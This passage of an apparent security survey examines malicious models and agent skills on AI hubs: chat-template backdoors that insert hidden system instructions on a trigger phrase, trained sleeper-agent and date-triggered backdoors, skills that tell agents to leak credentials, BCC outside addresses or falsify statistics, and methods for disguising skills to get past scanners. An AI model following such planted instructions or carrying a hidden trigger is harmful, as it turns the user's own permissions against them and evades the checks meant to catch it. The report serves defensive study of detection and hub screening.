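A "Caution" result leaves the most checking to the user, who can first look at the list of imports that Hugging Face shows beside the file and see whether the unfamiliar names belong to software the model should need. It is normal for an audio model to import parts of a well-known audio library, but an import that can start other programs or contact the internet needs an explanation, ideally in the publisher's documentation.

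As the YOLO models show, users can't tell whether a model is malicious from the names of its imports alone. If an import is unexplained, the user can look for a safetensors version from the same publisher, use a restricted loader, or choose another model. Hugging Face recommends sticking to trusted publishers and relying on signed commits, which help show that a change came from its supposed author. This is probably enough for a widely used model from NVIDIA, but if the publisher is unknown, an unexplained import is a reason to refuse the file.

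The survey gives no false-negative rate because nobody has checked its "safe" and "caution" files by hand. A malicious file among the 5,840 labelled "safe" would appear in the table as a success.

### What field counts leave out

Every count of malicious models depends on what the searcher looked for. The malicious share was 0.08% in Ali and Case's search and 0.03% in Digregorio and colleagues'. Düzgün's five malicious repositories make up 0.002% of those with GGUF files, a share about 36 times lower than Ali and Case's. The three searches covered different formats and used different methods, so the gap doesn't show that the hub became safer. Düzgün's total of 3.27 million repositories is especially easy to misread because the published findings concern templates and bytes hidden in GGUF files. A Python miner like those in the Qwen2 campaign could have been online without being counted.

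Counts of malicious models also leave out other parts of the hub, such as Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages for hosting small web apps. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Spaces to advertise fake cheats for computer games, about 700 times the number of models in Düzgün's count of five. At least one installer carried a program that steals data from Windows machines.

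A single-day scan misses models that have already been removed. Düzgün's scan could not have found the AI agent's 13 repositories, because Hugging Face had disabled them two days earlier. The number of malicious models online at any moment is roughly the number uploaded each day multiplied by the average number of days each stays up. If they stay up for a week on average, finding five at once would suggest about 260 uploads a year. This estimate assumes a steady upload rate, which is doubtful when the five models came from only two accounts, but it shows how far a one-day count can fall below a yearly total.

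Undetected uploads are the largest gap in this record. The known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers, since more careful ones leave fewer clues. Pluto Security worked from backup files the attacker had forgotten, and JFrog had an agent that published its own secrets.

Counts of malicious models can also overstate the number of criminal attacks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that JFrog, which flagged about 100 models in an earlier scan of Hugging Face, acknowledged that other security researchers might have uploaded some of them. About 20% of the flagged models could open a reverse shell, which makes them dangerous to load no matter who made them.

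Many of these numbers come from security vendors, including Rapid7. ReversingLabs and JFrog sell scanners, and JFrog supplies one of the scanners that Hugging Face uses. HiddenLayer sells security for AI models. Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, alongside the findings. They all have a reason to emphasise threats and to look hardest for the kind their own tools detect. These incentives are a weaker reason to doubt that the malware existed, because most of them published repository names or hashes that others could check, and Hugging Face took the models down.

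Commercial interest affects the headlines more, particularly when they count downloads as victims. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the title but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times, and automated systems may fetch it without anyone using it. Many of the Mir2k downloads must also have predated the harmful template. Those users received the trojan without the instruction that would have led them to start it, and later users were safe unless they ran the command.

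The figure of 2,428 is not a firm upper limit either. Faisal reports that the counter had reached 2,807 by 28 November, and it did not include the copy on Ollama. Hub counts also miss files that people share privately.

Attackers can also inflate download counts. Claw Times reports that the fake Privacy Filter had 667 likes, nearly all from accounts that HiddenLayer thought were automatically generated, and that its 244,000 downloads may have been partly artificial. A high count makes a model look trustworthy and helps it trend, so the same number that serves as a warning sign also attracts users. Neither a hub's staff nor its users can tell from the total how many real people are behind it.

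The fake Qwen2 models had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from a single repository, but the malware's later activity is better evidence of harm. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably all in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later. At least some infections were therefore real, though a small number of powerful servers could have earned that much. Antipov adds that removing the miner may leave a back door in place, so the harm to an infected server's owner may go beyond lost computing time.

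JFrog had the clearest view because the AI agent's malware sent stolen data to Hugging Face repositories. No real victim's data had arrived by the time Hugging Face disabled the repositories.

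## Tests of templates and weights as hiding places

An attacker who controls a model's output can cause harm even if loading the model runs no code from the file. People rely on the model's answers and copy the code it writes into their projects, and agents act on its output.

An attacker can store pieces of malware as inert data in such a model's weights, use the chat template to add instructions that the user never sees, or train the model to show a behaviour only when a trigger is present. Each method needs a different check, and only the template is easy to read.

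### Malware stored in the weights

Neural networks usually have more weights than they need, so someone can overwrite many of them with little effect on the results. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) used this spare capacity to store 36.9 MB of real malware in a 178 MB image-recognition model. The malware took up about a fifth of the file, and accuracy fell by no more than 1%. At least half of VirusTotal's antivirus engines detected each of eight malware samples submitted alone, but none flagged the models containing malware. Storing malware as weights breaks up the byte patterns that antivirus signatures match.

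The stored malware does nothing when a user loads the model, because the software treats it as ordinary numbers. The experiment assumes that a separate program on the victim's device extracts and runs the malware. An attacker who has such a program on the device has already compromised it, and uses the model only to deliver more malware discreetly. The method is therefore less dangerous to ordinary hub users than the antivirus result suggests. The Mir2k campaign relied on users to extract its trojan, but the trojan was stored after the weights, not in them.

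### Instructions in a chat template

A chat template combines the user's message with any system instructions, which normally come from whoever runs the application. A malicious template can add another system instruction, which the model can't reliably distinguish from the legitimate ones. If the template adds it only when the user's message contains a trigger phrase, it produces the same text as the original template for every other message. The weights don't change either, so the model behaves normally in tests that don't include the phrase.

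The earlier demonstration came from Pillar Security, an AI security company. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (2025) described an altered template for one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. A demonstration on one model could not show whether others would respond the same way, and according to Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*, this gap led to a larger study with Fujitsu.

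In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger phrase. In one experiment the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers to factual questions, and in another it was to include a link to the attacker's site. They also tested three of the models as agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that checks whether an agent carries out an attacker's task.

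| Outcome | Without the trigger | Altered template with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers | 89.6% with the original template | 14.8% |
| Attacker's link, visible | 0% | About 90% |
| Attacker's link, hidden from the reader | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's link, encoded | 0% | 67% |
| Attacker's task carried out, GPT-OSS 20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| Attacker's task carried out, Mistral 8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% |
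| Attacker's task carried out, Qwen3 8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% |

The phrase alone, or the altered template alone, changed factual accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

Larger models were often more susceptible to the attack. Under it, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered 0.2% of the questions correctly, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 67.6% correctly. Fogel and colleagues link susceptibility to how well a model follows instructions, although they don't claim to have established the cause. One exception was Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, which resisted the attack more than its 7-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 8B did comparatively well as an agent, but often because it ran out of room for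 its answer while still reasoning.

The choice of inference engine, the program that runs a model, made little difference. The team repeated the tests with three models on four engines, and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is unsurprising, because each engine runs the template before passing the text to the model.

Defences against prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions in the content that an agent reads, did not help much either. They try to stop the agent from trusting outside content, but the template's instruction arrives as part of the system's own content. On a second agent benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral 8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

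In a small demonstration with a web-browsing agent, the altered template made the agent send test payment details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger. The agent also completed the purchase each time, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything. In three trials without the trigger, the agent sent nothing to the server. Stronger evidence that the attack stays dormant is that the original and altered templates produce identical text until the trigger appears.

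### Whether the hub's scanners noticed

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered GGUF models to Hugging Face, and the hub's scans flagged none of them. The team published a screenshot of one completed scan and then removed the models. *BadTemplate* (2026), another study of template attacks, reports that Hugging Face's checks and an LLM reviewer were largely ineffective.

The scanners were built on the assumption that a file is safe if it cannot run harmful code on the user's machine. The altered templates used only ordinary template features and caused harm only through the model, so they contained no malicious code for the scanners to find.

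Hugging Face's site could also mislead users who checked the template themselves. In 2025, Fogel found that its page showed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository, though other files can have different ones. Anyone checking a model therefore needs to read the template in the file they will use. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

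Pillar sells a product that detects malicious templates, so it benefits from concern about them. But the later attacks on Hugging Face justified that concern.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

An attacker who can train a model can teach it a hidden rule, usually called a backdoor, without changing the template. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes models that Anthropic researchers trained to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular tag. Several kinds of later safety training failed to remove the backdoor.

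A trigger can also be something that appears in normal use. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained to leak data through an extra tool call when its system date is in 2026, while its visible reply stays the same. No code is needed to delay the activation, and a test with an earlier date would probably miss the leak.

Reading the file does not reveal such a rule because training spreads it across many weights whose effects depend on one another. Legitimate fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) also changes the weights, so a difference from the original model is not suspicious in itself.

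Guessing the trigger is impractical without a way to narrow the search. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases, so ordinary test prompts will almost never include the trigger unless the attacker chose a common phrase.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) that no efficient detector can find. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

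One of their results applies to any classifier, but only when the detector can query the model without looking inside it. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If digital signatures are secure, no efficient detector can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

Their other result covers two simple kinds of network that rely on randomly chosen features, and it holds even if the detector has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training method on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers. No efficient detector can then distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard. For one kind of network, the problem is related to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the other it is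 finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

These proofs are in one way stronger than Cohen's argument about viruses, because they give one construction that defeats all efficient detectors, while his shows only that every detector fails on some program. But the result for detectors that can read the weights does not cover today's large language models or every way of installing a backdoor.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the more common case in which the attacker trains on poisoned examples, with the hidden rule entering only through their labels. The argument is short:

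1. If training installs the rule successfully, the training method has learned the rule from labelled examples.
2. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same method and learn the rule too.
3. So any rule that an attacker can install this way is one that a defender can reconstruct, and a rule too hard to learn cannot be installed.

Tests on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters agreed. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. This is encouraging for investigators who already have examples of a trigger, but a hub screening a new upload has none, and Kaneko's proof provides no way to get them.

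### The best detection results so far

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, reports the strongest published results for a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor. The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 outputs with different settings. These outputs often reproduce parts of the memorised examples. The scanner then looks for repeated fragments and tests whether adding them to ordinary prompts changes the model's attention and output in the way a trigger does.

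The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to give a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because zero false alarms in 13 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21% at 95% confidence. The tests also used mainly fixed trigger phrases, and the team warns that attackers could use context-dependent triggers or train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

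Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried Microsoft's approach on their own backdoor. They instead train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

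This method ranks prompts for a person to read instead of giving a verdict. The researchers scored the top ten prompts on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The ranking scored up to 0.74 for a backdoor about Harry Potter and 0.34 for a copy of Anthropic's example, compared with about 0.01 for random order. The researchers had added some topics close to the triggers to the pool of prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A hub would have to make sure its own collection was broad enough.

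Defenders can sometimes find a trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compares a suspect model with its trusted original and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that original, looking for a token to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. When Khilar adapted the attack to avoid detection, the method found none of 16 triggers, and most of those backdoors still worked.

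Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Khilar cites a classifier that separated clean from poisoned weights perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Qin, Hua and colleagues, a different team from DITTO's, tried to identify a backdoor's trigger when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

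### What a hub could check today

| Hidden content | Available check | Likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a template | Read each distinct template and approve its exact text | A few hundred hours of reading at first, then only new templates | A reviewer may misunderstand a disguised instruction |
| Malware bytes in weights | Compare the weights with the original publisher's | Cheap for exact copies | Fine-tuned and compressed versions differ for innocent reasons |
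| Trained behaviour | Run a scanner such as Microsoft's | Hundreds of generations per model | Unproven against attackers who adapt |

In *Trust at Inference Time*, James Hodgkinson of the data-analysis company Splunk surveyed the templates in about 157,000 GGUF models that were on Hugging Face in January 2026. The survey needed only about the first 20 MB of each file, which often runs to several gigabytes, and processing took around ten seconds per repository. Processing all the repositories one at a time would take 18 days at that speed. Removing duplicates and grouping similar entries left about 50 templates to read, and none was malicious.

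Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Reading them all, at five minutes each, would take about 260 hours. The hub could then store a hash of every approved template and hold back only unfamiliar ones for review. An edited template would have a new hash, so this would also catch changes made after approval. The same check would cover the template files that come with safetensors models.

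Automatic rules would take less work but be less thorough. Comparing each template with the publisher's original would flag many harmless customisations. Fogel and colleagues also suggest searching for a combination of features typical of their attack, a rule that would have flagged both of the altered files they considered. But they wrote the rule knowing what those files contained, and they acknowledge that an attacker could disguise the pattern. The malicious addition was fewer than ten lines long, and templates can run to hundreds, so it would help to show reviewers only the lines that differ from an approved template.

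Scanning weights for trained behaviour would take far more computation. At one new upload every seven seconds, 510 generations per model comes to about 6.3 million generations a day, before the scanner has tested any possible triggers. Not every upload is a language model, but if most were, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 120 alarms a day. A hub could reasonably begin with its most downloaded models, because a missed backdoor there would reach the most people and scanning fewer models would produce fewer alarms to investigate.

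## Malicious agent skills found on marketplaces

Anyone can read an agent skill, so it is easier to inspect than a model's weights. But deciding whether a skill is malicious is often harder, because the text may not show whether an instruction serves the user or someone else.

### Harm written as ordinary instructions

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service, of which it classed 6,637 as malicious. In 62% of those, the harmful part was entirely in plain-language instructions rather than code. One skill for looking up World Health Organization statistics told the agent to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, whatever the real figure was.

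An agent follows a malicious skill's instructions with the user's permissions. Security researcher Ian Ahl, quoted by The Hacker News, argues that a malicious browser extension compromises one system, whereas a malicious skill may compromise every system the agent has credentials for. Security software on the machine may not distinguish the attack from a trusted agent's normal activity.

Many instructions are also legitimate in one setting and harmful in another. VirusTotal found a skill for writing sales emails that told the agent to BCC an outside address on every message. A company that archives its correspondence might give its own agent almost the same instruction. VirusTotal also looked at skills that tell the agent to act without informing the user or to write to its long-term memory. It did not report how many were malicious, because legitimate skills contain similar phrases and simple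 rules could not reliably separate the two.

A mismatch between what a skill claims to do and what it does is weak evidence of malice. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a tool that checks for such mismatches across a skill's description, code and written instructions, and reports that most skills deviate from their declared behaviour. Few of those skills can be attacks, and a hub that blocked them all would lose most of its catalogue.

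Deliberate concealment is rare by comparison. In 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%), the agent could read the harmful instruction but a person viewing the file in the usual way would probably miss it. VirusTotal calls this a lower bound. In most of the others, someone who opened the files could see the instruction, although it might look routine.

### The first wave on ClawHub

In early 2026, ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old publish skills, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on the site and found that 341 were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

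Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers disguised the skills as useful tools, including 111 for cryptocurrency and 57 for YouTube, and wrote in the documentation that users had to install another program first. On Macs, this program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it was a trojan that recorded keystrokes.

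The other six skills worked differently. Two hid a back door in the middle of working code, where it ran during ordinary use instead of at installation. Koi thinks the attacker expected reviewers to concentrate on the installation steps. Another, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

According to Unit 42, the antivirus company Bitdefender also reported in early February that about 17% of the skills it had analysed carried malicious payloads. ClawHub responded by adding the VirusTotal scans described earlier.

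Removing skills one at a time did not keep up with the attackers. Snyk (2026), a company that sells software security tools, describes a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads that ClawHub removed on 3 February. Snyk found a renamed version on the site later that day.

### Why the counts disagree

Later counts range from well under 1% to almost a fifth of the skills examined. *Technical Report* (2026), also from Snyk, counted confirmed malicious payloads on several marketplaces. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports a much larger count by ESET, another antivirus company, for the first half of 2026.

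| Count | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Early February | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| Koi | Early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *Technical Report* | 5 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| ESET | First half | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| VirusTotal | October | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% |

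The figures differ partly because researchers count different things. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads and found that 13.4% of skills in the same sample had at least one critical security issue. The Hacker News reports that 283 skills, or 7.1% of what appears to be the same sample, had flaws that could expose credentials. A badly written skill that prints a password in a log is dangerous, but its author may have meant no harm. ESET likewise flagged about 25,000 skills as suspicious, roughly eight times as many as it called malicious.

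Copies also have a large effect on these counts. VPN Central reports a higher count for ClawHavoc of 1,184 packages from 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. VirusTotal attributed 314 malicious skills to a single publisher in February. The number of malicious skills is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers. It still matters to users, because dozens of near-identical fakes make a search more likely to return one.

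The samples also differ. Koi examined every skill on one hub, ClawHub, whereas VirusTotal's October figure covers skills submitted to it, which may include many that someone already suspected. The figures also depend on when the skills were counted. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell because ClawHub grew even faster.

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues decline to use ClawHub's own scan results to estimate how common malicious skills are, which is sensible because the scanners so often disagreed. Koi's early count is probably the best available for ClawHub, because it covered the whole site and a person checked the positives. But it describes a few days when one campaign was very active, and nobody checked whether Koi had missed any malicious skills among the 2,516 it passed.

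### Skills that serve only as lures

Within days of ClawHub adding VirusTotal, researchers found a campaign whose packages contained almost nothing for it to detect. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills, 37 from one account and three from another. They were presented as tools for tasks such as managing a to-do list or searching the web, and each included instructions to install a supposed OpenClaw program from an outside website. The site looked like an official product page but delivered malware.

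According to OpenSourceMalware, the skills scanned clean because they contained no malicious code. The scan covered only the package, so it could not detect harmful content hosted on an outside site.

The campaign may be partly an adaptation to the new scans, as OpenSourceMalware presents it, but ClawHavoc had already sent people to outside pages before ClawHub started using VirusTotal. The main change seems to be that the attackers removed the encoded commands that many earlier skills contained and scanners could easily recognise.

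The campaign's skills were much easier to spot as a group than individually. One account had published 37 skills in a short time, including five versions of a coding agent and four of a search-engine optimiser, with random characters at the end of their names. All 37 required the same unfamiliar program. A hub could detect this pattern by comparing uploads from the same publisher, without deciding whether any one skill is malicious.

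Because all 40 skills relied on one website, taking it offline disabled the lure in all of them at once. Vercel, which hosted the site, had done this by 9 February. The takedown was especially useful because ClawHub's public backup on GitHub kept copies of skills that the hub had deleted. OpenSourceMalware says it raised this with OpenClaw several times, but people who copied the backup could still receive the malicious skills.

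### Five skills that ClawHub did not block

Unit 42 examined ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five harmful skills that users could still download. For some of them, it reports the scanners' results as of mid-May.

| What the skill appeared to be | What it did | Verdicts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trading assistant for Mac | Directed the agent to a site that delivered a password stealer | ClawHub's audit: "Pass" |
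| Second trading assistant from the same account | The same | None in the text, though a screenshot seems to show "Review" |
| Connector for services such as Reddit and Spotify | Delivered Atomic Stealer | VirusTotal: clean. ClawScan: in review in the text, "Pass" in a screenshot |
| Adviser on overseas financial products | Recommended products through links that earned the publisher commission | Not given for each scanner |
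| Service for launching a cryptocurrency token | Pooled agents' money in the operator's wallet and let the operator buy first at the lowest price | Not given for each scanner |

Unit 42 says all five skills passed existing detection tools at the time of its analysis. It doesn't report how many skills it examined, so the five cases don't establish a false-negative rate.

The two trading assistants are the least excusable misses. Their server and malware were new, so a signature for the older malware would not have matched them. But they reused a lure found in more than 300 of the ClawHavoc skills, which security companies had publicly described three months earlier. A simple text rule based on those reports would probably have caught both.

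The connector's publisher exploited limits on file size by filling a documentation file with so much meaningless text that many scanning tools would skip it. If a tool skips a file and then reports that it found no malware, the hub may show a pass for content that was never scanned. The hub could have rejected this upload with little risk of blocking a legitimate skill, because a skill's documentation has no good reason to be that large.

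JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, but it was still available on ClawHub in mid-May. ClawHub could have removed it based on JFrog's published report, without having to detect it itself.

The financial adviser skill is harder to classify. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to always use the list's referral links. Comparison websites also earn commission, and nothing on the list had to be malware. The skill harmed users by presenting advertising as the agent's own advice. Unit 42 also considers the publisher's site malicious because it had appeared in earlier attacks.

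This publisher could change what the agent recommended at any time without editing the skill, so approval of such a skill covers only the outside content as it was when reviewed. The cryptocurrency skill raised a different problem because its instructions contained the operator's plan from the start. A reviewer would have had to recognise a financial scheme in which the agents put up the money and the operator took the best price.

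OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### Tools that turned harmful after approval

In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated the problem with a harmless test skill, changing the outside content only after the skill had passed every check (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

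Attackers made a similar switch the next month on skills.sh, Vercel's registry of agent skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an account that copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name. The copies were clean when skills.sh first recorded installations on 5 July. On 11 July the publisher added instructions that made agents download and run a credential-stealing program. The skills were eighth on the site's trending list that day.

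The harmful instructions were in a secondary setup guide, which the agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The main skill files described real tasks and referred the agent to the guide. A reviewer who read only the main file would have missed the attack, as would a test in which Paperclip was already running.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and their repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, on 2 August. The skills had been harmful for 22 days. The same attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI in July, and defenders identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the PyPI packages contained the stealer from the start, but it suggests that screening for ordinary code packages was well ahead of screening for skills.

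The skills had more than 1.7 million installations in total, but far fewer people were affected. Zenity Labs says the counters don't represent unique users and many of the skills came from the same repository. Several skills each showed about 300,000 installations, so someone who installed the whole family may have been counted about six times. Some installations also predated the harmful version, and the stealer ran only if an agent followed the setup instructions.

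Zenity sells security for AI agents, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out, and it announced a scanning tool along with the research. The announcement, Zenity (2026), also mentions an unnamed malicious skill that gained over 250,000 installations while "remaining undetected for several months". The Paperclip copies were harmful for only about three weeks, so the claim must refer to another skill or be inaccurate.

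An earlier case involved a different kind of agent tool, an MCP server, which connects an agent to an outside service. The server, postmark-mcp, connected agents to the email service Postmark, and its developer published it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Koi reported in September 2025 that the first 15 versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

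*MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, includes a finding by Google's open-source security team that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16 and leaked email by blind copy. The developer deleted the package without explanation after Koi made contact.

The common claim that the tool was trusted and harmless for months before it turned malicious is less well supported. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the harmful version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the 15 clean versions were all published within two days and are little evidence of a long-established reputation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days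 after the harmful release.

Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day is also speculative. Koi guessed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Automated systems also download npm packages, and a package only ten days old gives little basis for a weekly average.

### An autumn campaign with malware in the package

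Some attackers still include the harmful part in the skill itself. On 26 November 2026, AIR reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony, which had been running since July. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) says that the attacker published supposedly improved copies of popular skills for coding agents. The copies came with a genuine, validly signed Windows program that loaded a malicious component stored beside it, and that component installed a trojan.

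One of the skills was still on skills.sh when AIR reported it, marked as having passed three independent security audits. Zahn reports the same result in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, but both articles draw on AIR's research. The audits' failure is more surprising here than in the cases involving outside websites, because the malware was inside the package. The main program's signature was valid but didn't cover the file next to it. Since most skills consist of text and scripts, a hub could at least require human review of any skill that includes a compiled Windows program.

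AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware after the original account had disappeared. Of these, 413 were forks, copies made under other accounts. The total also includes a fake computer game and 20 genuine repositories that the attacker altered with a stolen access token, so it is not a count of malicious skills. Copies like these can stay online after a hub removes the original page.

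### What daily re-scanning can catch

The cases above suggest that the daily re-scans OpenClaw promised in February would help with some changes and do nothing about others.

| What happens after approval | Whether a daily re-scan can help |
|---|---|
| The publisher edits the package | Yes, if the scanner recognises the new content as harmful |
| Scanners learn to recognise malware already in the package | Yes, if they analyse the package again |
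| A file remains too large for the scanner to read | No, the result will be the same each day |
| Content on an outside site changes | Only if the scanner visits the site and receives what users receive |
| Nothing changes, but the instructions were deceptive from the start | Only if the reviewer improves |

The Paperclip copies are the strongest argument for re-scanning. A capable scanner could have caught the edited setup guide by 12 July, three weeks before anyone removed it. But the trending list showed 46,600 installations of the six leading skills on the day they turned harmful. A hub would protect more people if it kept offering the approved version until it had checked the new one. It could also show reviewers what had changed, which for postmark-mcp was one suspicious line.

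ClawHub looks up skills by hash, so re-scanning an unchanged skill might return the old verdict without a new analysis that could use newer threat information. If ClawHub kept to its promised schedule, it re-scanned the connector with the oversized file at least 45 times between JFrog's disclosure in March and mid-May, yet VirusTotal still showed the skill as clean.

Outside content is the hardest to re-scan. A hub could save a copy of every page a skill tells the agent to read and flag any changes, but ordinary web pages change constantly, so most alerts would be false. A malicious site could also recognise the scanner and show it a harmless page. For a skill like the financial adviser, which fetched a new list at every use, even an accurate scan could be out of date within minutes.

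A successful re-scan also protects only future users unless the hub warns people who have already installed the skill. When the developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm, existing copies kept sending out email. Koi offers a tool that checks the skills on a user's machine against its list of malicious ones, and a hub could do the same with its list of removed skills.

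## Controlled tests of agent-skill scanners

Researchers have also tried to get harmful skills past the scanners, which gives some idea of how much effort an attacker needs. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* describes a June 2026 test with four harmful skills. Trail of Bits aimed one at ClawHub's checks (VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own LLM reviewer). It aimed the other three at Cisco's open-source skill scanner and the scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk that skills.sh uses.

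All four skills got through, although one passed the LLM reviewers only some of the time. Three took less than an hour in total to devise and build. The fourth took a few hours because its wording needed trial and error. These results are good evidence that the scanners would not have stopped a competent attacker for long, though four successes don't give a miss rate.

In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub and wrote a program that disguised each one in two ways without changing what it did. With the heavier disguise, at least 90% of the skills passed each of eight scanners. The lighter disguise succeeded more than 80% of the time against most of them. The disguises did not seem to make skills less useful, since two commercial coding agents did no worse on ordinary tasks with disguised skills than with the originals.

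The 90% figure is less general than it sounds, for two reasons. The bypass results omit one of the nine scanners Ji and colleagues surveyed, the only one that relies on a language model alone. They also describe the labels on the ClawHub archive as noisy, and a harmless skill mislabelled as malicious would count as a successful evasion. In a second experiment, they used 622 real malicious skills that they could run. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of these in their original form and about 10% in either disguise.

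### Why one scanner's scores range from 2.5% to 98.6%

Three recent benchmarks also tested Cisco's scanner, with very different results. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,740 skills from public collections and tested scanners on the collections it had held back.

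| Study | Setting of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, real skills | Described as static | 98.6% | Not tested |
| Ji and colleagues, benchmark skills | Described as static | 64.0% | 2% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Static, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With a small LLM | 85% | 67% |
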